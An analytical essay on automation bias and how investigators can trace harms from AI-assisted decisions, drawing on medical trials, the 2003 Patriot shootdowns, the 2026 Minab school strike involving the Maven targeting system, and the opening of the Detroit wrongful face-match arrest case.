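Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial after 20 hours of training on language models, which included evaluating their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the first group's diagnostic reasoning scored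 84.9 percent on average and the second group's 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Participants were free to ignore the advice, but about 70 percent in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those was about 28 points.

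Both groups could see ChatGPT's advice, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, made that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that incorrect AI advice lowered the professionals' accuracy significantly below baseline.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

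| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures also compare wrong advice with correct advice, so the gap includes both the harm from wrong advice and any help from correct advice. Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases with wrong advice right.

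Such results may not be specific to machines. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate whichever label it had. An investigator who blames trust in the machine should therefore consider whether the operator would have deferred to a colleague in the same way.

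The operator might also have made the same mistake without the machine. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often that happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant on the screen and some without. In the unassisted consultations, the assistant still ran in the background, hidden from the doctors. The doctors' top three diagnoses included a correct one in 74.6 percent of assisted consultations and 62.3 percent of unassisted ones.

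When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnoses matched it 55.8 percent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 percent of the time if they could not. If seeing the suggestion never steered anyone away from it, about seven in ten of the doctors who saw it and made the same mistake would have made it anyway. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the true proportion could be higher. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant, although the data are public. An investigator who finds that a doctor and a program reached the same wrong diagnosis still has to show that the program influenced the doctor.

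One way to detect over-reliance on a machine is to record the operator's judgement before the advice appears. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, follows an earlier proposal to measure automation bias by counting the correct first judgements that people abandon for wrong advice. It also notes that the evidence on time pressure is mixed, although rushing is a common explanation for over-reliance.

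Counts of this kind can be low when the system is good. In a 2026 trial, pathologists reviewed lung samples with and without a new AI model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which introduces the model, reports that its prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 32 observations, readers became less accurate after seeing the AI's output, and 12 of these met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. By contrast, Dratsch and colleagues made 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong, and the Pakistani trial altered half. Those trials better show what happens once the advice is wrong, which is the situation an investigator usually faces, but they exaggerate how often a very accurate system gives wrong advice.

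### Correct advice that people do not use

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access missed most of its potential benefit. This could be under-reliance, with physicians rejecting good advice from the model. But they might instead have asked it poorer questions than the researchers did, and so never received that advice.

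*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials that found larger benefits from AI. In one, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than those without it, though more slowly. In the other, a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming an opinion. Physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, notes that the losses tend to occur in judgements and decisions, while teams do better at creating content. This weakens the criticism that the operator should have caught the error. An operator who overrules a system more often will catch more of its errors but also reject more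 of its correct outputs, and investigators of a single harm see only the error that got through.

### Soldiers and targeting software

Experiments so far suggest that soldiers do not defer to machines, contrary to what many writers on military AI assume. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explanations of the recommendations reduced the aversion. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) about what appears to be the same study, one of the researchers reports that people in the experiment approved strikes more readily if human intelligence officers, not the system, had supplied the information.

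Refusing a strike that the machine recommends is under-reliance only if the recommendation was correct. A soldier who demands more evidence when civilians are nearby may be using uncertain advice well. Participants in an experiment also know that nobody will die, which could make them more or less careful.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public. According to Defense One (2026), the researchers had considered that the pressures of battle might make soldiers more likely to trust faulty outputs. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, but they were students completing tasks in a survey, so the result may not apply to soldiers in battle.

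*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with the help of a human or an AI adviser. People who knew least about AI tended to be slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore increase over-reliance, so an investigator should ask what an operator's training covered as well as whether she had any.

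### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases?

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between trusting a system the wrong amount and failing to tell its good advice from its bad. Telling people to trust the system less can help only with the first problem.

In an invented example, a customs officer at a port looks at scans of 1,000 containers. For each one, she writes down her own view, sees the software's recommendation and then decides whether to open the container. Her first view matches the recommendation for 800 containers and is correct for 700 of these. The two differ on the other 200. Some of those 200 scans are clear, while others are cluttered because the cargo is dense.

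| | Clear scans | Cluttered scans |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 120 | 80 |
| Software right | 100 | 20 |
| Officer right | 20 | 60 |

The operator's best policy is to follow the software on clear scans and her own view on cluttered ones. She would then follow the software in 120 of the 200 disagreements, or 60 percent. Guo and colleagues call this percentage the appropriate reliance level. They count only disagreements because nobody can tell whether she relied on the software when her view matches its output.

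In fact the officer follows the software in 80 percent of disagreements, and she does so equally often on clear and cluttered scans.

| Situation | Symbol | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | – | 780 |
| Software alone, the better of the two | R₀ | 820 |
| Best use of both | R | 860 |
| Best possible result for someone who follows the software in 80% of disagreements | Rᵐ | 840 |
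| The officer's actual result | B | 812 |

The two losses are then

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀) = 20/40 = 0.5

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀) = 28/40 = 0.7

Dividing each loss by 40 expresses it as a fraction of what the team could gain over the software alone. The fractions add up to more than 1 because the officer did worse than the software would have done without her.

The operator over-relied on the software, measured by how often she followed it. Suppose her manager tells her to trust it less, and she cuts the rate at which she follows it to exactly 60 percent but still ignores how cluttered the scans are. Her reliance loss falls to zero, but she makes 804 correct decisions, eight fewer than before. She needed to know when the software was weak, which she could not learn from a general warning.

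The example also shows why Guo and colleagues reject the usual definitions, which depend on whether the advice for each decision turned out to be correct. The officer does worse than the software alone, which suggests she relies on it too little. Yet she made 64 of her 88 mistakes in the disagreements by accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance under the usual definition.

They applied the measure to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI of similar ability. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions reduced it far more. In another, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, but the AI was so much better than they were that even perfectly combining their judgments with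 the AI's would hardly have improved on the AI alone. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who committed to a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

An investigator could use the measure to decide where to look next. If the reliance loss is high, the investigator could examine what the organisation told operators about the system's accuracy and what it rewarded them for. A high discrimination loss suggests that operators lacked information about when the system fails, or did not use it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, found that cues about the accuracy of ChatGPT's advice, both in general and on each case, raised scores by 7.6 points, which supports the idea that missing information can be the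 problem. If the best use of both the operator's judgement and the software is barely better than the software alone, the operator had little chance of catching the software's errors without introducing as many of her own.

The calculation needs the operator's own judgement, the system's advice, the final decision and the truth for many cases. Few workplaces record the operator's own judgement, so an investigator would usually have to collect it in a trial like the substitution test. Someone must also decide how bad each kind of mistake is, because a missed bomb matters more than a needless search. If every case is different, the method can only put upper and lower bounds on the best achievable result. Guo and colleagues assume that the operator chooses between her own view and the machine's, which leaves out operators who combine the two or ask for more time. The result is an average, so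 an investigator cannot use it to establish why an operator accepted a particular recommendation.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in less than two weeks.

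The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The system sent an identification signal (IFF, for "identification friend or foe") and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired a missile that killed both airmen.

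The board listed eight groups of contributory factors. The table classifies five problems from its findings by the type of failure.

| Problem | Type | The board's view of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world | Organisational factor | They should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq |
| The Tornado's IFF did not reply, most likely because of a power failure | Input failure | A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the engagement |
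| The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used | Organisational factor | Their absence made the accident more likely |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US | Organisational factor | With a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and "trust the Patriot system" | Organisational factor | After a delay, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed |

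The computer applied the criteria as programmed, so the model did not fail by its specification. On this evidence, the operators did not fail either, because they followed the rules of engagement and had only a minute to act. The Tornado's crew had checked their IFF switches, but the cockpit may not have shown that the power had failed. If the power failure disabled both modes, the unencrypted codes might not have saved them either.

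The American account was narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the US military's media service DVIDS, attributes the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder. The shootdown would not have happened without that failure, but it probably would not have happened without the decision to fire early either. Mentioning only the transponder makes it seem that a fault in the British aircraft was the sole cause.

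The operators' trust in the system contributed to the shootdown, and there is evidence of that trust apart from the shootdown itself. Their training taught them to trust the system and concentrated on recognising general threats instead of false alarms. FlightGlobal reports that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before, and that its newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks. But a more sceptical crew would have had little to check. The missing IFF reply was consistent with either a missile or a friendly aircraft with a fault, and the battery could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring unit. The crew could have waited for the track to change, at the risk of being hit if the missile was real.

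On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, both batteries reported a missile, and the command centre ordered the battery that appeared to be under attack to launch status. The command centre may have taken the two reports as independent confirmation, but if both batteries used the same software and criteria, the reports were much weaker evidence than that.

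The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence units did not share a common picture of the airspace, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third shortfall was that Patriot operated largely automatically and training taught operators to trust the software.

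The Board considered that design suitable for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If it had mistaken one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have made about eight false detections, nearly as many as there were real missiles. Patriot probably stopped all nine missiles, which was a good reason to trust it against them, but nobody could tell from that record how often it would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

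### When does "over-trust" explain an event?

Saying that a crew fired because they over-trusted the system is circular if the only evidence of over-trust is that they fired. The explanation needs evidence from before the event, such as training materials, a record of how often operators checked outputs, or a comparison with people who did not see the advice. Such evidence exists for the Tornado case, where a board made a finding on training, and for the Uber case, where video shows where the operator looked throughout the trip. In both cases, the evidence also raises questions about the organisation that allowed or taught the habit.

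An investigator then has to show that less trust would have changed the outcome. The operator must have had something else to check, time to check it and authority to act on the result. At the Israeli cheese factory, the cheapest policy was to follow every alert, so an operator who followed a false one was relying on the sensor as much as they should. On the Vincennes, the computer's data were correct but the crew acted on a different belief about the aircraft, so warning them against trusting the computer too much would have made a repeat more likely.

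The term "automation bias" also doesn't apply when the person never saw an alternative. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) describes automation bias as a commander choosing the wrong target from several plausible ones because the system's recommendation carries too much weight. If the software has already removed the other options, the commander has no alternatives to weigh, and the essay argues that institutions that misdiagnose this problem will fix the wrong thing. *What is Human in Judgment?* makes the related point that some risks of military AI come from decisions by senior organisations, not from an individual operator's bias.

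In White's case, the public evidence does not show whether the operators' trust in the system contributed to the harm. The published summary of the investigation does not explain why the batteries identified his jet as a missile, and the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such failures. The operators may have trusted the system too much, or they may have had no information that contradicted it.

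## How did a school in Minab pass every targeting review?

US planners had years to identify the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to identify a moving object. The school had stood in Minab, in southern Iran, for almost a decade. At least two missiles destroyed it on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran. News of the war had just reached the school, and staff were calling parents to collect their children.

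The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Just Security describes those buildings as a lawful target, so the dispute is about the school.

Counts of the dead differ mainly by date. In March, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people had died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). The UN human rights chief cited a reported 168 in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026). In April, the county prosecutor lowered the toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian deaths, has since identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40 percent of the bodies were at first unidentifiable, which may explain the higher early counts.

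### What is official and what is not

The US military opened an inquiry in March. Officials say its report has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released it by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of the evidence about causes therefore comes from people who spoke anonymously.

Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, after interviewing more than two dozen current and former US officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* and The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarise it. CNN, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times have reported further details, again mostly from unnamed sources. The same officials may have spoken to several of these organisations, so matching reports do not necessarily confirm one another.

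The US government has said little on the record beyond stating that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an IRGC base. In July, President Trump accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been to blame, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the White House responded by attacking the record of the UN Human Rights Council. The mission's finding concerns a legal duty to verify targets and does not establish which step in the decision chain failed.

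| Step | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The site changes | By 2017, walls and separate entrances divide the school from the base; by 2018, it has a football pitch and play markings | Inferred from commercial satellite imagery |
| The record stays the same | The main targeting database still lists the site as an IRGC facility | Unnamed officials, via Bloomberg |
| An analyst notices | In 2019, an analyst records the changes in a tool with no link to that database | Unnamed officials, via Bloomberg |
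| Planners choose targets | The site goes into the Maven Smart System with its old classification and comes out as a recommended target for the first day | Unnamed officials, via Bloomberg |
| Commanders approve targets | Senior commanders bypass warnings that data on potential targets in Iran are badly out of date | Unnamed sources, via CNN |
| Reviewers check the target | Staff at each stage remain confident that the site is military, and no civilian-harm specialist looks at it | Unnamed officials, via Bloomberg |
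| Missiles hit the school | The missiles are Tomahawks, which Iran does not have | Inferred by weapons analysts from fragments; unnamed US officials agree |
| The US responds | The attack "correlated" with US strikes on an IRGC base | Official US statement |
| The UN investigates | The US failed to do everything feasible to verify the target | Official finding of the UN mission |

The US military's responsibility for the strike is better established than the reasons for it. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation pointed to US forces (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Six days later, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might have led to the mistake.

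### The old classification and the 2019 note

An IRGC naval unit occupied the land before the school opened, so the classification was probably correct when somebody first entered it. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg there was clear evidence of the change and that the site operated openly as a school.

It is less clear what the targeting staff could see. The New York Times reported in June that they had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But images that old at the time of the strike would date from about 2019, and a commercial satellite had photographed the painted walls and the football pitch by 2018. The military's images may have been older than reported or less detailed, or they may have shown the school and the analysts did not recognise it.

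These possibilities need different fixes. If the images were too old, the failure was in the input, and newer images might have prevented the strike. If the school was visible, a substitution test, in which other trained analysts review the same images, could show whether better training or sharper images would help more than blaming the original analysts.

At least one analyst noticed that the site had changed, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst entered the observation in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, so it never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

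The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that the system had long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. Other sites have had old records too. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

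A commander reading the target database had no way to know the note existed. It was as if the driver's mate in the van example had reported the outdated map to the council, but the council had no contact with the company that drew it. This was an input failure for the people choosing targets. It was also an organisational factor for the military as a whole, because one part had information that another part needed and there was no dependable way to pass it on.

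The accounts differ on what the note said, which affects how much it would have helped. According to The Decoder's headline, it identified the building as a school, but the article itself and the summaries of Bloomberg's report mention only changes to the site. A note about new walls could simply have meant that the naval base was expanding, whereas a note that identified a school would probably have removed the building from the list. An investigator would therefore need the note's exact words before concluding that a link between the two systems would have prevented the strike.

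### The warnings about stale data

A second set of warnings apparently did reach senior commanders. Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

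If CNN's account is right, the unlinked note cannot be the whole explanation. The commanders did not need the analyst's observation to know that their data needed checking, and they had the authority to hold back a target. But CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's, in which people throughout the process were highly confident that the site was military.

The two accounts may describe different people, with confident reviewers passing targets to commanders who had seen the warnings. Or the warnings may have applied to so many records that none of them drew attention to Minab. If 600 entries on a list of 1,000 carry the same warning, a commander cannot tell from it which ones are wrong, but still has a reason to order a check of the whole list or to leave some targets for later.

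Staff had little time for such a check. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, reports that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before the operation, leaving staff only days to assess and approve the list.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a further human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A single team working without a break for 48 hours on 1,000 targets would have had just under three minutes for each one. Ten teams would have had about half an hour. The number of teams is not public, so nobody outside the inquiry can say how close the actual time per target was to either figure.

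The lack of time mitigates the reviewers' responsibility, but not that of whoever set the schedule. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming at them. The school was a fixed building on a list that planners had prepared in advance, and the United States chose when to start the war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, drew much the same distinction to Bloomberg, between haste over pre-planned targets and haste under attack. The planners wanted to move fast to paralyse Iran's forces, including the IRGC's navy, before those forces could respond. That might justify attacking many sites at once, but not attacking a particular building without a current picture of it.

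Target vetting, an optional procedure in US doctrine, checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon AI programme, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. But both spoke after learning that the target was a school, and without having had to approve 1,000 targets that week.

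### What did Maven do?

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources, including satellite imagery and surveillance. Military staff use it to plan strikes on a single screen. It can suggest and rank targets and help match weapons to them. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior US officials describe using it to identify the most important targets and choose weapons. People familiar with the inquiry said Maven helped staff cut much of their work on target lists from hours to minutes.

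According to Bloomberg's sources, the school went into Maven under its old IRGC classification, along with the other potential targets. IRGC naval sites were high on the planners' list, and Minab is close to the Strait of Hormuz, so users would expect Maven to recommend an early strike on a site recorded as an IRGC naval facility there. That recommendation was not a model failure unless Maven's specification required it to check the record.

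Investigators reportedly had the computer logs, so they may be able to test this by replaying the original data to see whether Maven makes the same recommendation. They could then change the classification to "school" and run it again. A third replay could keep the original classification but add the 2019 note, to show whether Maven would have flagged the conflict if the two systems had been linked.

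It is harder to establish what would have happened without Maven. Albergotti's sources think the compound was already on a target list the US had compiled over decades. They say AI at present mostly helps the military identify unknown or moving targets, not known fixed sites. If so, Maven probably did not put the compound on the list, but it could still have contributed by letting planners prepare so many targets at once. With a slower process, they might have spent longer on Minab or left it for another day, but they might also have approved the same record by hand.

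Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and reports about its role conflict. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes the much smaller job of scanning and summarising documents. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in selecting targets. Amnesty International USA reports that Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software for this purpose. None of these accounts shows what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab record.

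### Why Maven's accuracy rate says little about Minab

According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent.

Maven's 40 percent error rate in recognising objects is a poor explanation for the strike on the school, because the targeting staff did not need Maven to find or recognise the Minab compound. They had its location and classification from the database. The program's accuracy would have made no difference if nobody had run it on a recent image of the site.

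The program's accuracy would matter if somebody had used it to check the site. Albergotti reports that reviewers who notice an anomaly commonly ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anybody ran this comparison for Minab. If they did, the relevant figure would be how often the software detects that part of a base has become a school. That rate could be much higher or lower than its rate for recognising objects.

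### Why several reviews did not add up

According to Bloomberg's sources, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all had a part in approving targets. Investigators found that confidence in the military classification remained high throughout. If each review depended on the same record, one mistake was enough for the school to pass them all.

In a hypothetical case, a patient is allergic to penicillin, but her hospital record lists no allergies. A doctor prescribes penicillin, a pharmacist checks the prescription against the record, and a nurse checks it again before giving her the drug. All three do their jobs, but none of them checks whether the record is correct, and the patient has a severe reaction.

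Suppose that in nine out of ten cases like this, nothing in the patient's file reveals the mistake. In the tenth, the file includes an old letter that mentions the allergy, and each reader has an 80 percent chance of noticing it. The chance that *n* readers all miss the mistake is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2ⁿ.

| Check | Chance that the mistake survives |
|---|---|
| One person reads the file | 92% |
| Three people read the file | 90.1% |
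| Ten people read the file | 90.0% |
| One person reads the file and also asks the patient, who gives the right answer 80% of the time | 18% |
| Three people check separate sources, each with a 20% chance of missing the mistake | 0.8% |

Seven more readers add almost nothing, because they can find only the mistakes that are visible in the file. Asking the patient once helps far more. A rule that requires three signatures gives the hospital the result in the second row, though a manager might expect the one in the last row.

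Shared sources also make people too confident. The nurse may feel safer because a doctor and a pharmacist have already approved the drug, even though they had no information she lacked. The command centre in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown may have made the same mistake when two Patriot batteries reported a missile.

In the Minab case, some reviewers also had different questions to answer. A lawyer who asks whether US forces may attack an IRGC base and a planner who asks which missile suits the building can both answer correctly and still approve a strike on a school. Neither question requires them to check whether the building is part of a base. Albergotti similarly argues that the last reviewers before the strike would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite images with current ones.

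Three separate sources were available: the 2019 note, recent satellite images and the internet, where Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. They would have been most useful to a reviewer who did not yet know the official classification, because someone who opens an image labelled "IRGC facility" may mistake a row of children's assembly markings for a parade ground.

### The civilian-harm team

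The military also had civilian-harm teams, whose specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Officials told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 percent across the Pentagon. The team at US Central Command, which ran the attack, went from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike, and the rules did not require one to.

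The cuts plausibly made it less likely that someone would spot the school, which would make them an organisational factor. It is much less certain that the old team would have prevented the strike. Ten people would have had to examine about 100 targets each, and planners in a hurry could have skipped an optional review. The team might have done better by starting before the final days, since it could have mapped the area around a fixed target at any time. The officials claimed only that a review could have reduced the risk to civilians.

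### Whose job was it to check the record?

Accounts of the strike disagree about whether to blame AI.

| Source | Attribution | What it mainly explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March | Humans, not AI, were to blame | Why the record was wrong |
| Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, September | Over-reliance on AI contributed, along with old data, haste and staff cuts | Why nobody caught the error |
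| Palantir's reply to Bloomberg | The company was not responsible for the data, and there is no evidence that its software was at fault | What the company had agreed to do |

Albergotti, writing in Semafor, blames the people who gather intelligence, study satellite images and build target lists. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make their mistake, because software can search far more information than people can, and a simple internet search might have been enough to catch it. His account appeared before investigators submitted the first version of their report in April. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and some of what they described was normal practice rather than what staff did in this case.

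Even so, the later reporting supports his main point, because the error began with human record-keeping. But the way the military used AI could still be at fault. If software could have found the school so easily, somebody had to decide whether to use it to check for schools, and whether staff could approve a target before that check.

Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although it remains unclear why. If those staff therefore did less checking of their own, they made an error of omission. The lack of an alert is evidence that intelligence is sound only if the system was checking for such problems.

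The evidence for over-reliance is still thin. A person who approved the target has a reason to say afterwards that the software should have warned them, so training materials or messages from before the strike would be better evidence than interviews. Staff had more than 1,000 targets to approve, so even those who distrusted Maven might have passed the record without checking it.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts provide. Palantir has a commercial interest in this division of responsibility, and its statement does not address whether Maven's ranking, or the speed it allowed, contributed to the strike.

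How the failure is classified depends on what Maven's specification required. If it required checking for outdated records, Maven failed by not flagging this one. If it did not, Maven met its specification and the failure was organisational, because staff were counting on a check that nobody had assigned. Uber's managers and operator had left a similar gap between them. Palantir has reportedly added such a check since the strike, which suggests that it was technically possible beforehand, but not that the company had a duty to provide it.

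CNN reports that the databases contained warnings about stale data, but not whether those warnings appeared in Maven. Whether they did could change this analysis. If Maven imported the classification without the warning, the interface left out the most important information about the record, and the staff's confidence is easier to understand. If the warning was plainly visible, staff could not reasonably say that they were waiting for Maven to alert them.

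### The Kabul strike of 2021

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab alongside earlier US strikes on civilians. In August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after US forces misidentified the people they were watching. The United States called it a "tragic mistake". The Air Force's review found communication breakdowns and confirmation bias (staff interpreted what they saw to fit what they already believed), and did not blame an algorithm.

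The Kabul strike shows that a wrong identification can go uncorrected until the attack even without AI. Maven may still have made a difference at Minab, where planners handled far more targets and some staff reportedly expected the software to check the data for them. In Kabul, US forces had live video of a car and misread it, whereas the Minab staff apparently worked from an old record and old images. A current picture of the school would have given them a much better chance of recognising it, but Kabul suggests they could still have seen a naval base if they had already decided it was one.

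## How does a wrong face match become a wrongful arrest?

In Detroit, police, a witness and a magistrate relied on one blurred picture from a shop camera, much as the reviewers at Minab apparently relied on one old record. On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store. Fifteen months later, police arrested Robert Williams, who was not the thief, in his driveway in front of his wife and two small daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face match.

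Williams sued, so much of the evidence is public. The state police examiner who ran the search describes it under oath in the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). King, a biometrics researcher paid by Williams's lawyers, reconstructs the search from the case files in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023). The account of the line-up and the warrant request comes mostly from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives Williams's side. Detroit settled without admitting liability, so no trial tested those allegations.

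### What the search returned

Detroit police waited five months before sending three stills from the video to the Michigan State Police. Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner there, chose one and cropped the other people out of it. King estimates that the thief's face measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that some of their software could work reliably with 35 pixels between the eyes if the picture was otherwise good. In this still, the light was poor, the thief's head was at an angle and his cap hid his forehead.

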